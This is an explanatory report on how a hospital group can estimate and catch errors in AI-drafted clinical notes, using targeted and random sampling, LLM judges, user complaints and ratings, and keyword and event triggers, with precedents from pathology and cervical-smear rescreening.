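With this sample, reviewers find an average of 4.2 errors a month instead of one, but the standard error is 24 notes, compared with 19.5 for a simple random sample. With these inclusion probabilities, the grader would have to place at least 13 of the 20 bad notes among its 1,250 to make the estimate more precise than one from a simple random sample. If it placed 16 there, the standard error would fall to about 15 notes. At first, the hospital will not know how good its grader is, so it should not assume that targeting has improved the estimate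 just because reviewers are finding more errors.

Excluding findings like the one that counts as 50 as outliers would make the estimate too low on average, because they are the only evidence of errors among the 18,375 unflagged notes that nobody read. It is reasonable to have a second expert confirm the error, since one wrong judgment there changes the total by 50. The hospital should also report flagged and unflagged notes separately. One error in 375 reviews is compatible with up to about 235 errors among the unflagged notes. The usual normal-approximation interval for the total runs from −39 to 155, and its lower end is impossible because reviewers have already found five errors.

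### Why every note needs some chance of review

Weighting cannot correct for notes that had no chance of selection. If the hospital never reviews routine notes, the four severe errors among them add nothing to the estimate. It will average 16 instead of 20, however many other notes reviewers read, and the hospital could not detect the gap from its own results. The hospital would also keep training its grader on errors from the types of notes it already suspects, so a new fault in routine notes could go undetected for as long as the programme runs.

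A very small chance of selection is nearly as bad as none. After a month with no findings, the upper bound on the number of notes with errors is about 3 divided by the smallest inclusion probability. That is 150 notes when the smallest probability is 0.02, and 3,000 when it is 0.001.

Kim and colleagues used defensive sampling, a safeguard that mixes targeted selection with uniform selection. They tried uniform shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, and in most of their tests the choice of share affected the savings only moderately. If the hospital devoted 300 of its 1,000 reviews to notes drawn at random from the whole list, every note would have at least a 1.5% chance of review, and no error could count for more than 67. With 500 random reviews, the limit would be 40. The random reviews also turn up errors that the grader rated as unlikely, which are the most useful examples for improving the grader.

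### Focused review in surgical pathology

Pathologists were comparing random and targeted review before anyone reviewed generated text. In the best-known comparison, published by Stephen Raab and colleagues in 2008, a second pathologist re-examined a colleague's diagnosed cases, first selected at random and later drawn from a few difficult subspecialties. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) gives the counts.

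| | Random review | Focused review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 7,444 | 380 |
| All errors | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors | 27 (0.36%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Reviews per major error | 276 | 32 |

Focused review found major errors nearly nine times as often. The counts are small, but a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 4 to 17, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study's design limits what else one can conclude. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors* compared five years of random review with a subsequent year of focused review of consecutive cases. Staff, caseload or the threshold for calling something an error may have changed in between. Pathologists who knew they were reviewing difficult cases may also have looked more carefully. A fairer test would have run both kinds of review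 in the same months, with reviewers who did not know how each case was selected.

The institution also chose the five subspecialties because they were difficult, so the result mainly confirms that errors were more common there. It does not show that reviewers are better at spotting an error in a focused review than in a random review of the same case. Even among these chosen subspecialties, the major error rate ranged from zero in two of them to 6.0% in the highest. If the 380 cases were split about equally, each subspecialty had 76, and one with no major errors in 76 cases could still have a true rate of almost 4%.

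Only the random review can support an estimate for the whole institution, because the focused review excluded cases outside the five subspecialties. The random review covered 3.5% of all surgical pathology cases, so each major error it found represents about 29 across the institution, for a total of roughly 770 over the five years. A hospital with generated notes would want both random and targeted samples, a combination the College also allows laboratories to use.

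Another study in the College's slides, by Renshaw and Gould (2006), estimated how many amended reports different selection rules could catch. Reviewing all breast, gynaecological, endocrine and non-gynaecological cytology material would have meant reading 26.9% of cases and caught 88% of the reports that the institution later amended. Reviewing only the nondiagnostic, atypical and suspicious cases would have meant reading 4% and caught 14%. Both rules find amended reports at more than three times the rate of random selection, but the 88% excludes errors that nobody had noticed. Renshaw and Gould also considered which tissues had the highest amendment rates at the same institution, which probably makes the rules look better than they would on new cases. For the hospital group, reading 26.9% of notes would take 538 hours a month.

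Targeting a broad category of cases can bring little benefit. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where a second pathologist reviewed every diagnostic biopsy, 55% of all cases, before the report went out. The College of American Pathologists lists a significant disagreement rate of 1.2% for that review and 1.7% for an earlier retrospective review. The two reviews differed in timing as well as selection, so the comparison is weak evidence against targeting. But a category that includes more than half of all cases must have less than twice the overall error rate.

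The College of American Pathologists' first guideline recommended that laboratories review selected cases, but it graded the evidence for targeted over random review as low, and the evidence for any one method of selection as very low. Its answers to common questions add that no consistent evidence showed what percentage of cases to review. The updated guideline, *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), strongly recommends having review procedures and reviewing cases in time to affect treatment, with moderate certainty in the evidence for both. None of its six statements recommends targeted over random review. Raab co-chaired the panel, but its evidence review did not include his 2008 comparison because it excluded everything published before 2015 (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026, methods supplement to *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*).

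### Rescreening cervical smears

For decades, US law has required cervical screening laboratories to combine random and targeted review. A laboratory must rescreen at least 10% of the smears its staff read as negative, including both cases chosen at random from the total caseload and cases from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. A qualified person must finish the second reading before the laboratory reports those results, so the errors it catches don't reach the patient. Federal guidance adds that the first readers should not know which slides the laboratory will select. The same precaution would help with generated notes if doctors might check a draft more carefully when they expect an audit.

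New York State's version of the rule, "Targeted Re-examination" (Wadsworth Center, 2016), applies the 10% to each cytotechnologist, the person who does the first reading. The definition of a high-risk patient has also changed with medical knowledge. According to CAP Today, under the College's current checklist, laboratories are to include negative smears from patients whose initial test found the human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancers.

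A laboratory that wants to estimate its overall error rate from a sample of high-risk and other slides has to record how each slide was selected. Suppose it has 10,000 negative smears, 1,000 of them from high-risk patients, and it rescreens 500 from each group. Each missed abnormality found in the high-risk group should count as two, and each one found in the other group should count as 18. If the laboratory instead divides the total errors found by the 1,000 slides rescreened, it will overstate its error rate whenever the high-risk smears have a higher error rate than the others.

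If the 10% of negative smears to be rescreened were chosen purely at random, even perfect rescreening would on average leave 90% of the missed abnormalities in place. In the 1990s, a machine called AutoPap 300 made it possible to choose the 10% by risk. It scored every negative smear, and staff rescreened those with the highest scores. In a test on 14,914 cases, the top-scoring 10% contained false negatives at three to five times the rate of a random selection. It included 35% of all false negatives and 52% of those with definite precancerous changes or worse. *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (1999) describes a laboratory that used both the scores and high-risk status to select smears for manual rescreening in 1997. AutoPap is a close precedent for an automated grader of clinical notes, and it left about two-thirds of the errors outside the group it selected.

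British laboratories instead gave every negative slide a rapid second look, lasting about 60 seconds. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts recommended this over fully rescreening 10% of those slides. A rapid look misses more errors on each slide than a full rescreening, but it covers every slide. The hospital group could not do the same with its present staff, because its 100 reviewer hours allow only 18 seconds for each of the 20,000 notes, too little to compare a note with its transcript.

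### Combining automated and expert ratings

An automated grader can do more than choose which notes experts read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats its ratings as data in a two-stage design. A language model rates all N outputs, and experts then rate n of them, chosen with known probabilities. The estimated average rating is

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [m_i + (δ_i/π_i) × (Y_i − m_i)]

Here m_i is the rating predicted from the language model's judgment, and Y_i is the expert's rating. The indicator δ_i is 1 if an expert reviewed output i and 0 otherwise. The first term averages the automated ratings. The second estimates their average error from the outputs that experts also rated, using the same inverse-probability weights as before. If the language model consistently rates outputs too high, the second term corrects for this. The estimate therefore remains valid when the language model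 judges poorly, but it is less precise.

To calculate a sample size, the hospital starts with n\*, the number of expert ratings it would need without any automated help. It also needs ρ², the squared correlation between the expert's rating and the prediction. If every output has the same chance of expert review, the paper's variance formula can be rearranged to give

n = n\* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n\*/N)

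With n\* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 automated ratings, the hospital needs 65 expert ratings instead of 200. Adding more automated ratings helps less and less, because the number of expert ratings, n, cannot fall below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. If ρ² is zero, the hospital still needs all 200.

These savings are realistic for a common outcome such as an overall quality score. For rare severe errors, even an excellent judge has a low ρ². Suppose it flags 90% of the hospital's notes with severe errors and only 1% of the others. Each month it would flag 18 notes with severe errors and 200 without, and ρ² would be 0.07. The hospital would still need about 2,810 reviews to match the precision of 3,000 random ones. To reach a ρ² of 0.7, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 3,900 notes without severe errors.

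A hospital can get much more from the same LLM judge by having experts focus on the types of output for which the judge predicts their ratings poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with 1,000 outputs, split evenly between a type for which the judge predicts expert ratings well (ρ² = 0.8) and one for which it predicts them less well (ρ² = 0.3). The most efficient design needs 94 expert ratings, most of them for the second type, while another design with the same precision needs 195.

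With rare errors the difference can be much larger. If the hospital's experts read all 218 flagged notes and a random 782 of the other 19,782, they are certain to find the 18 flagged errors, so only the two unflagged errors add to the sampling uncertainty. The standard error falls to 7 notes. A simple random sample would need about 5,800 reviews to match that. If the judge catches half of the severe errors instead of 90%, the estimate is still unbiased, with a standard error of about 15.5 notes.

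The upper bound improves much less. After reviewing 782 unflagged notes and finding no errors, the hospital can conclude only that the unflagged notes contain at most about 75 errors. Adding the 18 errors it has already found puts the upper bound for the month above 90, although the true total is 20. The judge's good record elsewhere may make such a high total implausible, but the hospital cannot rule it out from the month's sample alone.

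The design also depends on ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot. The paper warns that an overestimate leads to too few expert reviews, and recommends planning with a cautiously low value. If one note in 1,000 has a severe error, a pilot of 200 notes has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case it cannot measure the correlation. The method also treats the expert's rating as the truth, so the automated ratings cannot correct for errors that experts tend to miss.

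### Importance sampling of rare model failures

Researchers who test language models have a similar problem when a model almost never fails, and they use importance sampling, a form of inverse-probability weighting. They draw test cases from a distribution that favours likely failures, then multiply each failure by P/Q, where P is the case's probability under ordinary use and Q is its probability under the test distribution.

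Kim and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with changeable names and numbers, generated about 100,000 versions, and gave these to three small models. To reduce random slips, each model answered each version several times and the majority answer counted. The remaining failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which two-sevenths of the balls were blue.

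The method found these patterns automatically. It started with random versions, identified which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and made those more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it used the resulting distribution for the final estimate. In most cases, it reduced the number of test runs needed for an interval of the same width by a factor of about 1 to 17. The largest reduction was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. On another template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, there was no reduction.

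The record result depended on the model answering each version 16 times. With only four answers, the saving on that template dropped from 156 times to 1.06 times. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for single answers, where random slips hide the pattern. The single-answer case applies to the hospital because note-drafting software normally writes one draft per consultation.

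A second difficulty is the expert time needed to learn where failures occur. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, and each of the ten rounds used between 500 and 100,000 test cases. An expert needs 6 minutes to review a clinical note. A first round of 500 random notes would take 50 hours and, at the hospital's error rate, would contain a severe error less than half the time. The method couldn't start learning until reviewers had found several errors, which would take months at one error per 1,000 random reviews.

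The hospital could replace the experts with an automated judge during the search, but the sampling would then move towards whatever the judge flags. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of clean notes produces 200 false alarms a month, ten times the number of real severe errors. Importance sampling could estimate the rate of flagged notes very precisely but reveal little about the rate of dangerous ones.

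The same objection applies to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Its method pauses a model while it is writing, groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly, and continues more copies of those that seem more likely to fail and fewer of the others. Each copy carries a weight that keeps the final estimate unbiased for any choice of groups. However, the method estimates how often an automated evaluator's score crosses a threshold. It also works on only one fixed prompt at a time, and the version that groups answers by the model's internal state needs access to that state, which a vendor may not give a hospital.

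Risk targeting is more likely to greatly reduce the number of expert reviews needed when software can reliably check for the severe errors. A program can compare the doses in a note with the prescription system, or look for a recorded allergy that the note omits, and a hospital could run such checks on every note instead of a sample. Deciding whether a summary has played down a patient's chest pain takes clinical judgment, so the reduction depends on how well a risk score predicts what experts will find. In the hospital example, where the high-risk tenth of notes contains half of the severe errors, the best allocation of 1,000 reviews is as precise as about 1,300 random reviews.

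## Complaints and error reports from users

The hospital group's experts can review only 1,000 of the month's 20,000 notes, but most of the other 19,000 still have readers. Doctors sign the notes, pharmacists dispense the drugs that doctors order, and patients live with the results, so any of the 20,000 notes can prompt an error report. Some of these people also know things that a reviewer can't learn from the transcript. If the doctor says "fifteen" and the software transcribes it as "fifty", the transcript and the note will contain the same wrong dose, but a pharmacist may query it, or the patient may remember what the doctor said.

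*Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* compared five ways of finding such events, including a patient survey, pharmacists' reports and a review of medical records. The patient survey found the most, and no two methods found the same event. This lack of overlap is limited evidence that the methods detect different kinds of events, because reviewers read the records of only 150 of the 4,095 patients and so had little chance of finding an event that a patient had mentioned. But the pharmacists reported only problems with drug treatment, which suggests that what people report depends on which part of the care they see.

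### How an error becomes a report

The hospital learns of a severe error through a user's report only if someone notices the error, connects it with the AI tool, thinks it worth reporting, and submits a report that reaches someone able to judge it. The table uses invented probabilities for the hospital group. Each probability applies only to errors that passed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance | Severe errors left, out of 20 |
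|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the error | 40% | 8 |
| They connect it with the AI tool | 50% | 4 |
| They think it worth reporting | 60% | 2.4 |
| They submit a report | 50% | 1.2 |
| The report reaches someone able to judge it | 70% | 0.84 |

None of these chances is very low, but their product is only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.042. The hospital would hear about 4.2% of its severe errors, or 0.84 a month. A simple random sample of 1,000 notes a month finds one severe error on average and takes 100 reviewer hours, so the reports find nearly as many for much less reviewer time. If each error is reported independently of the others, the hospital would receive no report of a severe error in 42% of months.

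Suppose the hospital labels every generated note, adds a reporting button and sends all reports to one trained team. If the chance of connecting an error with the tool then rises to 90%, of submitting a report to 80% and of routing it correctly to 95%, reports will reveal 16% of severe errors, or 3.3 a month. The hospital still needs a sample because better reporting cannot reveal the 12 errors that nobody notices.

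Connecting an error with the tool that caused it is particularly hard with AI, because patients seldom see the software. According to Joyce and colleagues, they are least likely to see tools in the lower risk categories. A patient who finds the wrong drug in her record may well complain about the doctor, and staff may then file her complaint as an ordinary medication error.

Staff can have the same difficulty. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, covers two general chat tools that clinicians used mostly to draft notes and summarise care. The department had no AI-specific way to report problems and did not label notes written with the tools, so it could not readily detect patterns or investigate events. After an early warning from the inspector general, it began working to let staff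 report AI-related events through its existing incident system.

### Under-reporting in hospitals and drug safety

Research on ordinary medical errors shows that many are never reported, even when staff detect them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors, 539 of them likely to harm a patient. The records showed that staff had detected about 118 of the 539 (22%), but only about seven (1.3%) had an incident report. The researchers also watched nurses give drugs 7,451 times and saw at least one error on 2,043 of those occasions. None of these errors had an incident report.

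Staff may have noticed some prescribing errors without recording them, so 22% could be too low. The 1.3% is more reliable because it depends only on matching the audit against the incident system. At that rate, the hospital group would hear of one severe error about every four months. Its staff would also have to recognise that the software contributed to the error, which was not an issue in Sydney.

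In a Dutch study, patients' complaints captured few of the adverse events (injuries caused by care) that staff incident reports missed. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, took 498 adverse events identified in a review of 5,375 records at 14 hospitals and looked for them in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. Only 18 of the 498 (3.6%) appeared in any of the four, and only one appeared in both a staff report and a patient's complaint.

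Of the 348 sampled patients with at least one report on file, fewer than 5% had a report that matched an adverse event found by record review. Because the study used record review as its standard, it cannot show how many real injuries appeared in the reports but not in the records.

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of harm events among Medicare patients. Its later report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), seems to show progress. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events (35%), missed 49%, and gave unclear answers about the rest.

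However, the later figure includes other kinds of surveillance, so the rise from 14% to 35% does not show that staff report more. Hospitals had most often found the 94 events through record reviews or real-time patient monitoring. They were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm.

Staff missed events mostly because of judgment. In 46% of missed cases in the later study, they did not consider the event to be harm. In another 20%, TechTarget reports, they could not distinguish it from the patient's disease. Health Data Management's *Survey: Many Patient Harm Events Unreported* gives a more useful breakdown for the earlier study. Staff did not see 62% of all events as reportable, and another 25% were events they usually reported but didn't that time. Clearer definitions might help with the 62%, and an easier form with the 25%.

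Drug safety agencies, which depend heavily on voluntary reports, have the same problem. A review by Hazell and Shakir, summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared detected drug reactions with reported ones. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

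*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. In an Australian study of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions, the share reported was 47.5%. A hospital therefore can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying its complaints by a standard factor, because the factor would be about 2 for the Australian reactions, 25 for the Canadian ones and 77 for the prescribing errors in Sydney.

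### Why a count of complaints is not an error rate

Let N be the number of notes, p the severe-error rate and r the chance that a severe error leads to a report. The expected number of reports is N × p × r. The hospital knows N and the number of reports, but it cannot work out p without knowing r.

Suppose the group launches its software with labels and a prominent button, so that r is 16%. The 20 severe errors in its notes each month produce 3.3 reports on average. A year later, staff have stopped using the button and r has fallen to 4.2%, while a software update has raised the number of severe errors to 40 a month. Reports fall by about half, to an average of 1.7 a month, even though severe errors have doubled.

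A month without complaints is just as hard to interpret. If D notes contain a severe error and each has probability r of leading to a report, the chance that none does is (1 − r)^D. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 70 such notes if r is 4.2%, and about 230 if r is 1.3%, the rate in Sydney. The hospital would have to guess r, whereas it sets the chance of review when it draws a random sample.

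Comparisons between hospitals have the same flaw. Of the two hospitals that Westbrook and colleagues audited, the one with more incident reports had the lower error rate. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. Reporting rates had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction, and the researchers advise against using them to judge a hospital's safety. The number of reports these hospitals filed each year passed one million in 2013, compared with a total of 66,931 from 2003 to 2005. The researchers attribute the early figures to the gradual spread of the reporting system, which was new in 2003.

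The severity of reported events can also mislead. Joyce and colleagues note that near misses usually outnumber harmful events. But *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) found that among 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. People may be less inclined to report an error that somebody caught in time.

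### Ratings of two hospital chatbots

Rating buttons take less effort than complaints, but most users ignore them. At the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, clinicians can ask a chatbot in the patient record system to find information, summarise a history or draft part of a note. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe a pilot with volunteer physicians and later hospital-wide use in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*.

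| | One-month pilot | 8 May to 13 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Positive ratings | 25 | 90 |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | under 1% |
| Negative ratings per 100 conversations | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Although the number of users grew 37-fold, the hospital received fewer ratings a month than during the pilot (about 36 compared with 47). Negative ratings per conversation fell by 85%, but this is not evidence that the answers improved, because the negative share of all ratings rose from 47% to 53%. Griot and colleagues attribute the pilot's higher rate of feedback to enthusiastic volunteers who knew that researchers were observing them. They conclude that user ratings are not enough for monitoring and suggest random sampling of conversations and automated checks.

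They also suggest why physicians in the pilot often gave no feedback. Rating was optional and competed with patient care, and it did not seem worth the extra clicks when an answer was good enough. Some kinds of use produced no feedback. Physicians drafted notes in 73 pilot conversations and rated none of the results, although the pilot's average rate would have produced about seven ratings. A dashboard would therefore show no complaints about note drafting, which is the use closest to the hospital group's.

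An answer that gets a thumbs-up can still contain errors. One physician rated an answer positively but commented that the chatbot had wrongly described the patient's eye surgery. Another reported a hallucination because the chatbot mentioned palliative care, which was not in the record, but noted that the doctors were considering it. A count of thumbs-down ratings would include the second case but miss the first.

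Shah and colleagues report that about 5% of ChatEHR's users at Stanford give feedback, and that two-thirds of it is positive. The 5% is a share of users, so it can't be compared with the Belgian figure, which is a share of answers. Among rated answers that summarised a patient's history, 72.6% got a thumbs-up. Approval was higher when users phrased the request as a question (77.3%) than when they asked for a summary (67.3%).

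These ratings are consistent with the automated check's average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, because a summary can be useful despite a mistake, and users may also have approved summaries without checking them. The 72.6% approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how many summaries contain a dangerous error. ChatEHR offers a comment box only after a thumbs-down, so a user who likes an answer but spots a mistake in it has no obvious place to report it.

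### Designing the reporting channel

Everyone who might notice an error, including nurses, pharmacists, patients and relatives, should be able to report it. If a doctor and a pharmacist each have an independent 4.2% chance of reporting an error, the chance that at least one does is 8.2%. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a pharmacist may trust a dose that a doctor has signed. Pharmacists also need a direct line to a clinician who can correct the note, since a patient may be waiting for the drug.

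The hospital could show patients the note in its online portal, labeled as written with help from AI, with a link for reporting mistakes. It could also ask a random selection of patients whether their notes are correct. *Viewpoint: Patient safety in primary care* describes a survey in which 29% of 2,582 patients reported negative effects of hospital care, and physicians classed 71% of those cases as adverse events. This suggests that patients know of many problems they would not raise in a formal complaint, although the survey did not measure AI errors.

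Griot and colleagues point out that every extra click or text box in a report form lowers the response rate. But a thumbs-down alone does not tell the hospital whether the note had a wrong dose or an awkward sentence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that an incident report record the product and version, the setting, the output, what the user did with it, the severity and whether the problem has recurred. Software can fill in the version, time, clinic and draft when the user clicks the report button. The user need only add a sentence about what is wrong, and a reviewer can complete the rest.

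Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its usual safety report, as Joyce and colleagues describe. A separate AI form would be easy to overlook. When someone ticks the flag, a clinical reviewer for AI and the people responsible for the tool join the normal investigation. Concerns that are not safety events, such as poor usability, go into a separate register. The flag depends on the reporter knowing that AI was involved, so the hospital group should also check every medication or documentation complaint against its log of generated notes.

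Reports also need sorting by severity, because reviewers cannot examine them all at once. If users flag 1% of the group's notes, a full review of the 200 flagged notes would take 20 of the 100 reviewer hours. The group could use deadlines like these:

| What the report suggests | First response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A patient could come to harm soon | A clinician contacts the care team and corrects the record | One hour |
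| A severe error without immediate danger | An expert compares the draft with the transcript | Next working day |
| A minor error | Staff group it with similar reports | One week |
| A thumbs-down without a comment | An expert reviews a random selection | One month |

The Brussels team sorted incidents as they arrived and reviewed them systematically at monthly meetings. A monthly review is too slow for a report about an insulin dose. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend real-time review for serious events, and some healthcare managers interviewed for *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting* wanted an immediate alarm for them. Where a regulator imposes its own complaint duties, as Utah does for AI prescription renewals, review deadlines also have to meet those requirements.

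Collecting reports achieves little if nobody follows them up. In the 2025 US study, the inspector general had enough information to determine how hospitals responded to 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. Rules required hospitals to report 15 captured events externally, but they had reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

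People who report an error should hear what the hospital found and whether it changed anything. Howell and colleagues compared reporting rates with a staff survey and found more reports at hospitals where staff said they received feedback about changes (a correlation of 0.20) and where management encouraged reporting (0.26). There were fewer reports at hospitals where staff said those involved were punished (−0.18). These correlations are weak and do not prove that feedback causes reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also lists fear of punishment, workload and lack of feedback as obstacles. A short reply takes little effort, so it is worth sending even though the evidence is limited.

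### Searching for similar outputs

One confirmed report can reveal errors that nobody else has noticed. In the Brussels pilot, physicians reported four omissions in summaries. Three of the reports gave no details, so the team had nothing to search for. The other was detailed enough to lead the team to pathology results that the hospital's data system had not indexed correctly, a fault that could affect any patient with such results.

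After confirming an error, the reviewer should look for a likely cause and search the log for other notes that share it. Suppose a pharmacist reports that a note omits a penicillin allergy, and the reviewer finds that the doctor had used a new template. The log lists 400 other notes written with that template. If the patients' records hold their allergies in a standard field, a program can compare all 400 notes with those fields within minutes, and experts need to read only the mismatches.

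If the fault takes clinical judgment to recognise, experts can start with a random sample of the 400 notes. Reviewing 100 would take 10 hours. If none of the reviews finds the fault, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most 10 of the 400 notes have it. Finding one more case would be reason to read the rest and suspend the template. The group's monthly random sample would include only about 20 of these notes. If 10 of the 400 were faulty, that sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time.

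The search depends on records that the hospital must keep from the start. Without labels on generated notes, as at the Department of Veterans Affairs, nobody can list the notes to search. A report should also immediately stop any scheduled deletion of the recording and transcript.

Errors found this way should not count toward the random sample's error rate, but the 400 notes must stay on the list for the monthly draw. If the draw selects a note that staff have since corrected, reviewers should judge the original draft.

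## Keyword and event triggers

A trigger is a keyword or rule that sends a note to an expert when the note's text, or a later event linked to the note, matches it. Unlike complaints, triggers don't depend on somebody noticing an error and reporting it. A computer can check all 20,000 of the hospital group's notes for matches, and the experts read only those.

Text triggers flag an output based on its content. A hospital might flag notes that contain a dose outside the usual range, the name of a drug that is dangerous in the wrong amount, or a term related to self-harm. A law firm can check every citation in a draft against a case database and flag those with no match. These checks can run as soon as the software has written the draft, so an expert can correct a dangerous draft before anyone acts on it.

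An event trigger is a later event that an error might have caused. *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* describes a trigger as an easily measured event in routine data, such as an unplanned return visit within 3, 7 or 14 days. For generated notes, a hospital could also use a drug order that a doctor reverses soon after entering it. A law firm could use a filing it had to correct, and a public body could use a decision it lost on appeal.

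An event trigger can reveal an error that looks normal on the page, but sometimes only after it has hurt someone. Reviewers also have to wait for the event. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009), a manual for reviewing hospital records, lists readmission within 30 days as a trigger, so it tells hospitals to review only patients discharged more than 30 days earlier. If a hospital's vendor deletes recordings after 30 days, as the one in the Hawaiian trial did, reviewers who wait that long will have no recording to compare with the note. The hospital would have to keep recordings for longer or save each one as soon as a trigger matches.

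### Precision and recall

Precision (called positive predictive value in medical studies) is the share of flagged notes that contain a severe error. Recall is the share of all severe errors that are in flagged notes.

Suppose the hospital group's triggers flag 400 notes in a month and catch 8 of the 20 severe errors. Precision is 8/400, or 2%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%. Experts read 49 harmless notes for every dangerous one, but 2% is still 20 times the rate of severe errors among all notes. Reading the 400 flagged notes takes 40 hours and finds eight errors, while reading 400 random notes each month would find one error every two or three months.

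Broader rules usually raise recall and lower precision. If the group adds rules until it flags 2,000 notes and catches 12 errors, recall rises to 60% and precision falls to 0.6%. The extra 1,600 reviews find four more errors, or one per 400 reviews. That rate is still better than random selection, but the extra reviews would take 160 hours, and the group has 100 hours in total.

Precision means little without the error rate among all records for comparison. Unbeck, Lindemalm and colleagues (2014), in *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool*, tested 88 triggers on 600 randomly chosen records from a Swedish children's hospital. Of the 417 records with at least one trigger, 204 (48.9%) had a confirmed adverse event. But those 204 were 34% of all records, so a record with a trigger was at most 1.4 times as likely as an average record to have an adverse event. By that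 measure, the hospital group's triggers do far better, despite a precision of only 2%.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because reviewers need to read only the flagged notes. To measure recall, they also have to look for errors in notes that no trigger flagged. In the Swedish test, nurses looked for triggers first and passed on only the records in which a trigger suggested harm. No physician read the 183 records without triggers, so the test could not show how many adverse events the triggers missed.

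### Building a list and retiring rules

The natural starting point is a list of known failures, such as confirmed complaints and errors from earlier random samples. For each failure, the hospital looks for something a computer could have matched, either in the text or in the events that followed.

Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe this process for an event trigger called retract-and-reorder, which matches when a clinician enters an order, cancels it within minutes and enters it again with one element changed, such as the dose or the patient. The team used published research, national databases and their own incident reports to choose which types of error to look for, then checked that each pattern was common enough to be worth measuring. In one year, clinicians at their health system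 cancelled 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes.

To test a rule, researchers telephoned the clinician within six hours of a match and asked open questions about what had happened. Two clinicians then independently judged whether the first order had been an error, and counted doubtful cases as false alarms. For the rule for detecting a wrong dosing frequency, 130 of 151 matches were errors, a precision of 86%.

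The interviews also showed how to improve the rules. One false alarm came from doctors who replaced a 40 mg order with two 20 mg orders, so the team excluded cases where the total dose stayed the same. They also tried different time limits. With 5 minutes to cancel and 2 to re-enter, the frequency rule had a precision of 90% and matched 5,643 times. With 30 minutes to cancel and 10 to re-enter, precision fell only to 86% and matches rose to 13,186, including thousands of real errors that the stricter limits would have missed.

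The hospital group could not expect 86% from the same rule, because a wrong order can have causes other than a wrong note, such as the doctor clicking on the wrong line. The rule also misses every wrong order that nobody cancels, and Spector and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture errors that reach the patient. A canceled order is a reason to compare the note with the transcript, especially if it repeated a dose from the note.

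Rules need to be tested on notes that were not used to write them. If the group writes its rules after studying 30 known failures, the rules will probably match most of those 30, but this is weak evidence of how many new failures they will catch. *Monitoring Diagnostic Safety Risks in Emergency Departments*, a study protocol, describes a plan to review samples of both flagged and unflagged charts and compare how often each group contains a diagnostic error. Such a comparison can show that a trigger is better than chance, but the hospital also needs to know how many unflagged notes there are before it can estimate recall.

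Suppose the group's 400 flagged notes break down as follows, with each note listed only under the first rule it matched.

| Rule | Notes flagged | Severe errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in the note differs from the prescription | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Doctor reverses a drug order within 30 minutes | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Self-harm term in the transcript but not in the note | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Unplanned return within 7 days | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
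| Note mentions a blood thinner | 100 | 0 | 0% |

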